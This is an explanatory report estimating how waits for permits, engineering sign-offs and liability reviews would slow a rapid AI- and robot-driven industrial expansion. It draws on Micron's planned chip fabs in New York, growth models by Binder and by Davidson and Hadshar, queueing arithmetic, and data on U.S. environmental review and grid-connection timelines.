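# The cost of keeping humans in approval loops during rapid AI-driven industrial expansion

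## What are approval loops, and why would they matter in an AI-driven industrial expansion?

An approval loop is a point where work must stop until an authorised person approves it. For example, a town board grants a permit, an engineer seals a set of drawings, or a company's lawyers clear a contract before the next step begins. Industrial economies contain many of these points. Some researchers now expect AI systems and robots to take over most of the work between them, such as design, excavation and machine installation. If that work becomes much faster and people still have to approve it, approvals could limit how fast the economy grows. People disagree about whether the added safety would justify the slower growth.

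### Who has to say yes to a factory

Micron, an American maker of memory chips, plans to build four chip fabrication plants ("fabs") on 1,377 acres in the town of Clay, in central New York. Construction would take about 16 years, and the project would require more than $100 billion of private investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) lists the 34 major permits, approvals and consultations the project needs. A couple concern public money, and most of the others concern land, water, air and roads. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers decides on filling wetlands, the town boards decide on zoning and site plans, and the county decides on driveways that meet its roads. The state's environmental agency is involved in 16 of the 34.

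Even that list is incomplete, because it covers public bodies only. A large factory also needs private people to say yes.

| Who must say yes | What they check | Whom the check protects | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning authority | Whether the site and its use fit the local land plan | Neighbours and other road users | Permit |
| Environmental agency | Emissions, discharges, wetlands, protected species | People downwind and downstream, wildlife | Permit |
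| Grid operator and utility regulator | Whether the network can carry the load | Everyone else on the network | Permit |
| Licensed engineer | Whether the design will stand up and work | Workers and occupants | Sign-off |
| Safety inspector | Whether the finished work meets the code | Workers and occupants | Sign-off |
| Company lawyers | Contracts and exposure to lawsuits | The company and its shareholders | Liability review |
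| Insurer | How likely a loss is, and how large | The insurer's own money, and the lenders' | Liability review |

A *permit* is permission from a public authority, or from a body that runs a shared system, such as a grid operator, to do something that affects other people. Those people have no contract with the factory and may not know that it will affect them.

A *sign-off* is a qualified person's statement that a design or finished piece of work meets a standard. It protects people who cannot check the work themselves, and they trust it partly because an engineer who signs carelessly can lose their licence.

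Before a company commits to a project, a *liability review* determines who would pay if something went wrong. The review mainly protects the company's money, but it also benefits other people indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

These types of approval overlap somewhat. A safety inspector often works for the town, and a permit application often has to include an engineer's sealed drawings. Without the seal there is no permit, and a lender may not release the money until there is one, so a delay in one loop can hold up several others.

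### How long a yes takes

*Approval latency* is the time between asking for an approval and getting it. Micron applied for federal funding on 18 August 2023. The Department of Commerce approved the award in December 2024 but could not pay it out until the environmental review ended. According to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*, the department completed its formal decision on 16 December 2025, 28 months after the application. During that time, the local development agency and the Army Corps each held a public meeting to settle what the review should cover (about 175 people came to the second one), and the public then had until August 2025 to comment on a draft of many hundreds of pages.

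The federal decision did not end the process. In January 2026 opponents petitioned a court to annul every permit that relied on the environmental statement, according to a filing posted by Jobs to Move America (2026), a labour advocacy group. In June 2026 the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (2026) told Micron that its application for a further permit was complete and that technical review had begun. Micron had to print a notice in the official newspaper on one weekday of the following week.

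A short approval delay can also grow into a longer one when work is restricted to certain seasons. Micron had to finish clearing trees by 31 March, before the nesting season of the endangered Indiana bat, and ConstructConnect, a construction data company, estimated that the clearing would take two months. An approval that slipped from January to February could therefore have delayed the project by far more than a month.

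Approvals don't explain all of Micron's delay, though. The draft statement had the first fab running by early 2029, and Construction Dive reported that the final version moved this to 2030. Micron attributed the change to the industry's experience of how long new fabs take to build in the United States. Engineers call the chain of steps that determines a project's finish date its *critical path*. An approval that runs alongside slower work, off the critical path, adds no delay. Approvals might therefore matter much more in future. If construction became ten times faster, many reviews that now run harmlessly in parallel would be on the critical path, even though they took no longer than before.

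Latency depends in turn on *review throughput*, the number of cases that the available reviewers can decide in a given time. Suppose an office receives ten applications a month and can decide all ten, so nobody waits long. If applications double to twenty a month, the backlog grows by ten cases every month and reaches 120 after a year. The wait is the backlog divided by the throughput, so the newest applicant will wait twelve months, even though each reviewer works as fast as before. The wait keeps growing as long as applications arrive faster than the office can decide them. Faster building would bring more applications, so it would lengthen the queues unless the offices grew too.

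### Checking before, checking after, and not checking

Nearly everything described so far is *prior review*, in which someone checks a decision before it takes effect. The alternative is *later audit*, in which someone checks all decisions, or a sample of them, afterward. Prior review makes every applicant wait, including the great majority whose plans may be fine. Later audit avoids this delay but finds the bad cases after the damage has started.

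How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. An agency that discovers an unlawful discharge can order the plant to stop, but it can do much less about a wetland that has been filled. Micron's site needs nine million cubic yards of fill, some of it on wetlands, and the U.S. Department of Commerce counts the wetlands and streams in the construction area as irretrievably lost.

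Some arrangements fall in between. New York requires any building site that disturbs an acre or more of soil to obtain coverage under a general permit, a single set of conditions for all such sites. The state does most of the thinking once, when it writes the conditions.

A separate question is what role a person has while a machine does the work. For example, an AI system might run a factory's wastewater plant and adjust its valves.

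- With a *human in the loop*, the system proposes each change and an operator must approve it. The plant can move no faster than the operator. If the system proposes a thousand changes an hour, the operator has 3.6 seconds for each, and at that point the approval is probably a formality.
- With a *human on the loop*, the system makes the changes itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Nobody waits, but safety now depends on oversight latency, the time between a harmful action and a human correction that takes effect.
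- With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and no person is watching.

*Delegation* means letting an AI system make an approval decision that a person used to make. Both companies and government agencies can delegate. A company might let an AI system approve its contracts, and a permit office might let one decide routine applications.

### The industrial explosion

How much approval loops matter depends on how fast the rest of the economy could move. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made a first attempt to answer that question in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "industrial explosion" to mean fast, accelerating growth of physical production once robot factories can build more robots and more factories. They call the piece, which is the source of the numbers below, a rough research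 note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, AI systems give each of them advice in real time, and the same data let the systems reorganise whole factories. They estimate a one-time gain in physical output of about tenfold by multiplying three guesses: individual workers become about twice as productive, firms become about three times better run, and the number of manual workers roughly doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. This looks generous. The best firms do well partly because they hire the best workers, so the first two factors may overlap, and doubling the number of workers will not double output unless they also have machines to use. Still, even a threefold gain would be enormous by historical standards, and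 it needs no new robots. They think this stage could in principle arrive quite quickly, but that in practice its speed will depend on human adaptability and regulation.

The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. No single robot copies itself. A whole network of factories makes the parts for the machines that make the parts, and the network as a whole can reproduce. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. With today's physical technology and abundant AI labour to direct it, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a first doubling time of about one year, and they reach that figure by two routes:

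1. American manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half of its physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, which they treat as more than enough to offset the costs the simple sum leaves out.
2. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories from scratch, and in a hurry, stretches that to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in place of paid engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

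The paper treats the first route as more reliable. Its appendix gives a less precise estimate than the main text, with first doublings taking "on the order of a few years". Neither calculation accounts for permits, sign-offs or liability reviews, so both estimate what machines could do if no approval were required.

After that the pace would pick up. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from how costs have fallen with cumulative production in other industries that the robot population would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build a wide range of structures. They base their upper limit on speed on biology, where rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This stage is by far the most speculative, and the argument about approvals does not depend on it, because anything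 that doubles every year would grow about fivefold during Micron's 28-month wait. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar yearly doubling from American industrial statistics and expects regulation to slow the build-out without stopping it.

The world of late 2026 is well short of this. AI has advanced faster in cognitive work than in physical work. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report by Denain and Rivière (2026) from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners, in 2025.

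Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, four-legged robots every ten months, and robotic arms only about every eight years. Denain and Rivière warn against reading much into the humanoid trend, because the base is tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Newer counts fit both reasons. The market research firm Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 by the end of September, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that only 13% of first-half shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Even the totals are uncertain, since Counterpoint puts first-half shipments at about 22,000 worldwide, while Tao and Zhang's *China's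 H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone.

For the next few years, gears and buildings probably limit robot production more than permits do. Denain and Rivière find that the world's current output of precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, with people still running the factories. They also find that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Slow approvals may be one of several causes of that gap. Their best example, Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight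 months, which doesn't include any time spent getting permission to break ground.

More fundamentally, we should expect trouble because people do not speed up along with their machines. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), call this asymmetric acceleration. They ask the reader to imagine the past century with all its technological change, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A permit office would look roughly like that from inside an economy running ten times faster than ours, where a 28-month review would span as much technical change as 23 years do now.

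MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that decisions will get worse when there is less time to understand what is at stake, and they do not conclude that people should be taken out of the approval process. A rule that lets factories skip the queue would leave even less time. Whether to keep human approval therefore depends on what is lost and gained by waiting, not just on the length of the queue.

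## How much does waiting for approval slow an economy that builds itself?

Estimating how much waiting for approval slows the economy requires knowing how fast it would grow if nobody had to approve anything. The most detailed figures come from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) relies on input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how many cents of steel go into each dollar of cars. Companion tables record how much equipment and how many buildings each industry holds, and how fast they wear out. Binder uses the 2017 tables and covers 398 industries.

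An imaginary economy with a single product shows how such tables yield a growth rate. It has $80 worth of machines, which make $100 of the product a year. Of that, $50 is used up as material and $10 replaces worn-out machines, leaving a surplus of $40. If all of the surplus goes into new machines, the stock of machines grows by 40/80, or 50% a year. This is the economy's *self-reproduction rate*, the yearly rate at which its physical capital could grow if all its surplus went into making more capital.

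Binder does the same calculation for all 398 industries at once. He looks for the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth when all of them grow at the same rate and none runs short of what the others make. In that mix, machinery rises from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. He assumes full automation and no other new technology, and he counts the robots and computing that replace workers as part of what each industry needs.

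A 71-industry version of the calculation gives a growth rate of 0.53 a year if capital is used as much as it is now, and 0.71 if every plant runs around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate, or about 16 months in the first case and just under 12 in the second.

The third part of the series lets production methods change. Factories without workers need no offices, locker rooms or payroll departments. Some older methods also become preferable when labour costs almost nothing. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers, for example, ties up less capital per ton than a 2017 mill with five. Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The estimate relies on existing or historical technology, but some of its inputs are rough. For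 instance, his limits on how much cheaper and shorter-lived each kind of equipment could be made are engineering guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

These are maximum rates, and several things would lower them. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests only half its output would double every 20 months. In the 398-industry version, replacing fossil fuels lowers the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar power and batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. Robot and computing costs also matter more than Binder sometimes suggests. He wrote in an August 2026 essay that a tenfold increase in them would not significantly affect growth, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion* the same increase cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

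Vasco Grilo (2026), who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right, but a maximum growth rate is still a reasonable baseline for measuring how much output is lost while waiting for approval. If growth were slower, each wait would lose less.

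### Why electricity is slow to double

An economy can't immediately reach the mix of capital that grows fastest, because it starts with too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool plants. In the second part of the series, Binder works out the quickest route from today's American economy to that mix while holding consumption at its present level.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the country now makes so little of them relative to what rapid growth would demand. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors to grow. They already make up a large part of the economy, so there is less slack to redirect, and each extra unit of power takes a great deal of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's overall size. It takes 2.4 years to double with plants running around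 the clock and no construction delays. At normal use of capital, it takes 4.3 years.

Construction delays lengthen the time energy takes to double for the first time. Binder thinks robot crews could build a large structure in about half a year and install equipment in about a tenth of a year, for an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years. That lag raises the first doubling time from 2.4 years to about 4, and a lag of a full year raises it to 5.6.

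Each extra month of lag adds roughly three months to the first doubling, probably because the build-up happens in stages and each stage has its own wait. The economy needs machine-tool plants before it can have enough turbine factories, and turbine factories before it can have enough power stations. Later doublings come faster. With a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

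These lags cover building and installation but not the wait for approval. When Binder shortens the lags to what he thinks advanced AI could achieve, he removes all regulatory time. Power stations and transmission lines need many approvals, so any wait he has left out may add a lot of time in the power sector, which is already the slowest.

### What a wait does to compound growth

The long-run effect is easier to follow in a model with only one kind of capital. Binder uses such a model to explain construction lags. Applying it to approvals is new, and the results below are this report's own calculations.

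Suppose each dollar of capital produces *g* dollars of new capital a year. With no delay, the economy grows at rate *g*. Now suppose new capital starts producing only *T* years after someone has paid for it. The capital that comes into use today was paid for from the output of *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows steadily at some rate *L*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(*L* × *T*), where e is about 2.718. Today's additions are smaller by the same factor, so *L* equals *g* divided by e^(*L* × *T*). Rearranged, that is:

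*L* × e^(*L* × *T*) = *g*

The term e^(*L* × *T*) is the factor by which the economy grows during one wait. If the economy doubles while a factory waits for approval, its growth rate is half what it would be with no wait.

| Wait | Growth rate, if 0.71 without a wait | Doubling time | Growth rate, if 1.5 without a wait | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 12 months | 1.50 | 6 months |
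| 6 months | 0.54 | 15 months | 0.94 | 9 months |
| 1 year | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.73 | 11 months |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 24 months | 0.52 | 16 months |
| 4.5 years | 0.24 | 35 months | 0.33 | 25 months |

A two-year wait cuts the slower growth rate by half and the faster one by about 65%. After five years of steady growth at the slower rate, 0.71, an economy is about 35 times its starting size. With the two-year wait, it is only about 6 times its starting size and needs another five years to reach 35 times. A 28-month wait, the time between Micron's funding application and the federal decision, would lower the rate from 0.71 to 0.33.

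Long waits also reduce the value of better machines. With a 4.5-year wait, more than doubling the rate at which capital reproduces itself, from 0.71 to 1.5, raises actual growth only from 0.24 to 0.33, because growth then depends mostly on the wait.

The one-capital formula overstates the slowdown in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which delays only buildings and lets equipment arrive at once. With all the paper's industries included, a two-year lag on buildings lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.49. The formula gives 0.37 because it delays all capital, and buildings make up only about half of it.

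### How much capital an approval really ties up

The figures in the table are calculated as if the owner had paid for the whole factory and it then stood idle during the wait for a permit. This is close to true for some approvals, such as a safety inspection that a finished plant must pass before it opens, because the owner has already spent nearly all of the money. But most environmental and planning permits come before construction starts, when the owner has paid only for land, designs and perhaps some deposits on equipment.

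Even construction ties up less capital than its length suggests. Binder points out that the first materials in a six-month build are tied up for six months and the last for almost no time, so the average is about three months. Each month spent waiting for an early permit ties up much less capital than a month of construction.

If a company spends a tenth of a factory's cost before the approval wait and the rest afterwards, the growth rate *L* satisfies *L* × (0.1 × e^(*L* × *T*) + 0.9) = *g*, where *T* is the length of the wait and *g* is the growth rate without it. With a two-year wait, a growth rate of 0.71 falls to 0.58, a loss of 18%, compared with 50% under the simple formula. A growth rate of 1.5 still falls to 0.95, a loss of more than a third, so at very high growth rates even a small amount of idle capital slows growth substantially.

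This gentler result requires companies to apply for permits long before they can build. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.71 per year, a company that wants its permits ready in two years has to apply now for about four times as many factories as it can currently build. A maker of standard factories might manage that, but it would have to secure the sites, and reviewers would have to process many applications for factories that the economy can't yet build.

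Early filing cannot help the first wave much either, because few companies will apply to build thousands of robot factories before they know the robots work. The first wave may therefore face the full wait, which delays the expansion once but does not slow it permanently.

An approval adds no delay if other work on the project, done at the same time, takes at least as long. If a plant's permit and turbines both take 24 months, the permit doesn't hold up the plant. But if robots cut turbine delivery to 6 months, the plant has to wait another 18 months for the permit. Estimates based on how much permits delay projects today will therefore tend to understate how much the same permits would delay them once other work speeds up.

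The calculation also leaves out the efficiency lost as designs go out of date, which could be large. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If so, a robot factory that opens with a two-year-old design would be between 25% and 70% as efficient as one with a new design. The owner could update the design during the review, but a big enough change might restart the process.

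Filing earlier leaves a company with less idle capital, but its design is older when building starts. A permit that limits noise, emissions and water use but leaves the choice of machines open would avoid much of this trade-off. This approach would not work for a structural engineer's seal, which has to refer to a particular structure.

### When applications outrun the reviewers

So far the wait has been a fixed number of years. In practice it depends on review throughput and on how many cases arrive.

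An approval office can be slow even when it has enough capacity for its workload. Applications arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others, so reviewers are sometimes idle and sometimes swamped, and they can't save the idle hours for later. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from filing to decision is the average review time divided by the unused share of capacity. If a review takes two weeks of work, applicants wait an average of 10 weeks for a decision when the office is at 80% of capacity and 40 weeks when it is at 95%. Large offices with many interchangeable reviewers are faster at the same load, but their backlogs also keep growing if the load stays above 100%.

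The busier case has only 19% more applications than the other. If applications double every year, they grow by that much in about three months, and the office reaches full load about a month later.

After that the backlog takes over. Take an office that can decide 100 cases a month and now receives 80. Applications double every year, and the number of reviewers stays the same. Ignoring the random bunching:

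- After one year, 160 applications arrive each month, the backlog is about 225 cases, and a new applicant waits a little over two months.
- After two years, the backlog is about 1,800 cases and the wait is 18 months.
- After three years, the backlog is about 6,100 cases and the wait is five years.

Applications probably wouldn't keep doubling, because companies that can't get permits can't build the factories that would have led to more applications. The economy would have slowed to match the rate of approvals. Suppose an economy has 1,200 robot factories and its reviewers can approve 1,200 more each year. The number of factories doubles in the first year, then grows by 50% in the second, 33% in the third and 10% in the tenth.

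A fixed limit on the number of approvals a year is much more serious than a fixed wait for each approval. The economy still grows exponentially with a two-year wait, only more slowly, but a fixed number of approvals a year ends exponential growth, however quickly the office handles each case.

Approvals could keep up with a growing economy in several ways. Each application could cover a bigger factory, or one approval could cover a thousand identical factories. AI could prepare the files so that each reviewer decides more cases, or could make some of the decisions itself. The economy could also hire more reviewers, since automation should leave plenty of people free to do the work. Binder makes this argument more generally, about jobs that machines can't do. If people still have to handle one task in twenty, he reasons, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to that one, and production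 can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people.

For approvals, that argument holds for less time than it seems to. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, which might take four or five years at Binder's rates once growth is under way. The argument also assumes that people can change jobs quickly. An unemployed accountant might learn to check routine permit applications in a few months, but could not become a licensed structural engineer in that time.

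### Whether regulation could stop explosive growth

In a 2023 review of the arguments about AI and growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu thought it unlikely that regulation of AI training and use would prevent "explosive" growth. They defined explosive growth as world output rising by 30% a year or more, about ten times the historical rate, and "unlikely" as a chance of between 10% and 33%.

Their main reason was that a technology able to multiply output many times over would give governments a strong motive to allow it, especially if it also brought military power. They expected control of AI to look more like nuclear arms control, which has been patchy and has not stopped proliferation, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They also pointed to England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and banned the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both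 out anyway, and the government had abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

The English example is weaker evidence about permits than it looks, because England failed to keep its machines out of other countries but wasn't trying to hold up factories at home. Factories are also easier to control than knowledge. A chip plant covers hundreds of acres and needs a grid connection, so nobody can build one secretly in a town that has refused permission. In that respect, approving factories is more like approving nuclear power stations, the comparison that Erdil and Besiroglu rejected. The best reply is that a company refused permission in one place can build elsewhere, and Binder thinks some state or country would always approve.

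The calculations above support Erdil and Besiroglu on the effect of waiting alone. An economy that could grow at a rate of 0.71 would drop below 30% a year only if every dollar of its capital waited almost four years. At a rate of 1.5, the wait would have to exceed six and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar calculation for slow investment and found that plausible delays would cut growth to about 60% of its undelayed rate, which they considered small compared with the other uncertainties. Neither calculation includes a limit on the number of approvals.

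*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to their review from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, comes closer to that problem. It argues that "our current institutions simply do not support the economic throughput they envision". Erdil and Besiroglu had cited China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15%, as a sign that 30% was not absurd. The essay answers that China was catching up from a low base, and that a rich economy could grow so fast only by overriding property rights on a huge scale and replacing many of its institutions. The argument is mainly about what would have to give way before explosive growth could happen, and approval loops would be among the first.

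Binder's published tables don't establish the more recent claim, in the notes to Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that roughly annual doubling holds up even under "heavy regulation". A two-year lag on buildings alone stretches his doubling time to 17 months, and his model has no limit on review throughput.

#### Slow steps that hold back the whole

Many economists expect much slower growth for a broader reason, which Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call the problem of weak links. When a product needs many different tasks, doing more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's example that a desk computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.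 Software is about 2% of the American economy, and in Jones and Tonetti's model an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) fits a model of this kind to American data since the 1950s. In an early draft, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. A later draft, from March 2026, still carries a warning that the numbers may change.

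*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking the work as the last weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight holds back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of AI research. Machines rapidly get better at the tasks they can do, but the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, so those tasks end up limiting the pace of research.

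Binder's general answer to weak links is convincing for services like babysitting, but not for approvals. He accepts that babysitting and singing may stay human and become expensive, but he counts steel and robots rather than GDP, and a shortage of babysitters doesn't stop anyone from making steel. A permit, however, is part of the process of building a steel mill, so if the person who grants it is slow, there is less steel.

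Approvals also differ from most weak links in that a legislature can remove them, whereas a repair too delicate for robots requires someone to invent a better robot. The limit lasts only as long as people want to keep it, so forecasting how long approvals will slow the economy partly means forecasting politics. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives one reason to keep it: the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also make its dangers arrive sooner, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

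Much of the remaining disagreement concerns timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than they allow. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues suggests that runaway growth remains possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

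The Foundation for American Innovation's essay describes two other limits that might constrain growth before approvals do. Research gets harder, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth per person steady. People can also consume only so much, so if owners of capital did nothing but build more capital, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. Binder's calculation avoids the first objection because it doesn't depend on new ideas. He replies to the second that rival companies and countries would keep reinvesting to avoid falling behind, which is plausible in an arms race but less obviously so in an ordinary market.

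How much waiting slows growth depends largely on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. The harshest version of the delay formula assumes that all capital stands idle for two years. At today's growth of about 2%, that wait removes roughly 4% of the growth rate. At the 13% of Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario it removes 18%, and at Binder's rate of 0.71 it removes half.

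## How long do permits and sign-offs take now, and what does the delay cost?

The White House says that environmental reviews of American energy projects take about 4.5 years, which matches the longest wait in the growth calculations above. Official data support a much shorter time for most projects.

These reviews come from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which has required federal agencies for more than fifty years to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. The most thorough kind of review produces an environmental impact statement, like the one for Micron. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020), the White House office that oversees the process, found that reviews of this kind from 2010 to 2018 took an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5 years, measured from the public notice that opens a review to the agency's decision. That average is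 probably the source of the White House's number, but it is out of date and covers every federal agency and every kind of project.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.5 years and a mean of 3.8 years for 2021 to 2024. The mean is higher because a few reviews take much longer than the rest. Of the 1,903 statements agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A quarter of the reviews in the Council on Environmental Quality (2018) data took less than 2.2 years. The median is the better guide for a company planning one factory, and Micron's 28 months were close to it. An investor paying for a hundred factories should care more about the mean, since the slowest projects tie up money the longest.

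The figures above combine energy with other projects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, reports energy reviews separately. Of about 32,000 energy-related reviews, 91% were "categorical exclusions", which take days or weeks and cover types of action that normally do little environmental damage. The other 9% needed either a full impact statement, which the law now limits to two years (three if exceptionally complex), or a shorter environmental assessment, which it limits to one year.

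So 4.5 years is wrong for a typical energy review, but the 91% is not very reassuring, because it counts a small action the same as a long power line. Zapatka and Landau point out that a few major projects can matter far out of proportion to their number. They also find that larger solar farms are more likely to get a full review, and many of the plants in an industrial explosion would be large.

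The official count of permitting time also starts late. *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan, 2026) reports that companies have had to spend months on studies before an agency would call their application complete and open the public process. Alex Herrgott, who ran the federal permitting council in President Trump's first term, says agencies have now stopped this practice.

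Reviews are probably faster in 2026 than the official data show. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) lists 195 new categorical exclusions and an emergency procedure that can permit energy and mineral projects in under 28 days. A law signed on 3 December is also meant to speed up permits, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). But Ted Boling, a lawyer who worked on permits in government for decades, told Soraghan that agencies have not released enough data to tell whether the process as a whole has sped up.

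### Power lines, reactors and other countries

New power stations also have to wait to connect to the grid. A developer files a request, and the grid operator's engineers study what new equipment the network would need and who should pay for it. Once both sides sign an agreement, the developer can finish building and connect. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a yearly survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that the median plant completed in 2024 took 55 months from request to operation, up from 22 months in 2008.

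The wait grew to more than five years in 2025, according to the laboratory's newer data, which the American Public Power Association summarises. It may since have started to fall. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the laboratory's data partner Interconnection.fyi, reports a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 in 2025. However, the 2026 figure covers only six months, and the median could have fallen just because the mix of regions changed.

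Nuclear licences take years, but construction has taken longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took just under four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The first entered service more than eleven years later. The commission's staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 20 months after the company applied.

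The European Commission said in 2022 that permits for a wind farm could take up to nine years. A 2023 EU directive limits permitting for onshore projects to one year in areas that governments have set aside for renewable energy and two years elsewhere. China's environmental assessment law gives officials 60 days to decide on a full report after receiving it. Both are legal limits, not measured times, and the Chinese limit excludes the months it takes to write the report. Tesla's Shanghai plant gives a rough idea of the shortest total wait. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and broke ground in January 2019, so land, design and permission together took about six months. Shanghai badly wanted the plant, so an ordinary applicant might have waited longer.

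Waits also vary a lot within one country. The Dreier Roundtable, a programme at Claremont McKenna College, quotes figures from the White House Council of Economic Advisers for large apartment projects that need an official's discretionary approval. The median permitting time was 7.5 months in Boston and 33 months in San Francisco. Apartment buildings in the two cities can't differ that much, so local rules and permitting offices probably explain most of the gap.

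Private approvals are far less well documented. No public body appears to collect data on how long engineers take to seal drawings or how long lawyers and insurers take to clear a project.

### How much of the wait is someone deciding

An AI system that made decisions instantly would save only some of this time. The amount saved depends on what happens during the wait, and the best-documented example is an apartment building in Los Angeles.

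*How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) finds that a project that takes five years from site purchase to completion spends about six months preparing its application and 18 months under review. The remaining three years are mostly construction. GlobeSt's *Los Angeles Must Speed Approvals to Meet Housing Goals* (2023) reports similar proportions from a study of every apartment project Los Angeles permitted from 2010 to 2022. Approval took 1.5 years of an average total of 3.9.

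The table compares the Los Angeles case with a federal impact statement. The lawsuit count comes from the law firm Carlton Fields, and the other federal figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality.

| Part of the wait | Los Angeles apartments | Federal impact statement | Would a faster decider help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | 6 months | Before the official clock starts | No |
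| Waiting in the queue | Part of the 18 months | Part of about 2.4 years | Yes |
| Active review | Part of the 18 months | Part of about 2.4 years | Yes |
| Corrections and requests for more information | Part of the 18 months | Part of about 2.4 years | A little, by finding gaps sooner |
| Final decision once the analysis is done | Part of the 18 months | 2.8 months (median) | Yes, apart from any legal minimum |
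| Appeals and lawsuits | Opponents appeal about one in five state environmental reviews | 100 to 150 lawsuits a year over all kinds of federal review | No |

Nobody has measured the three middle parts separately. Agencies have not consistently recorded when work on a statement stopped or whose fault it was. Zapatka and Landau say a lack of data has prevented anyone from working out which steps cause the delay.

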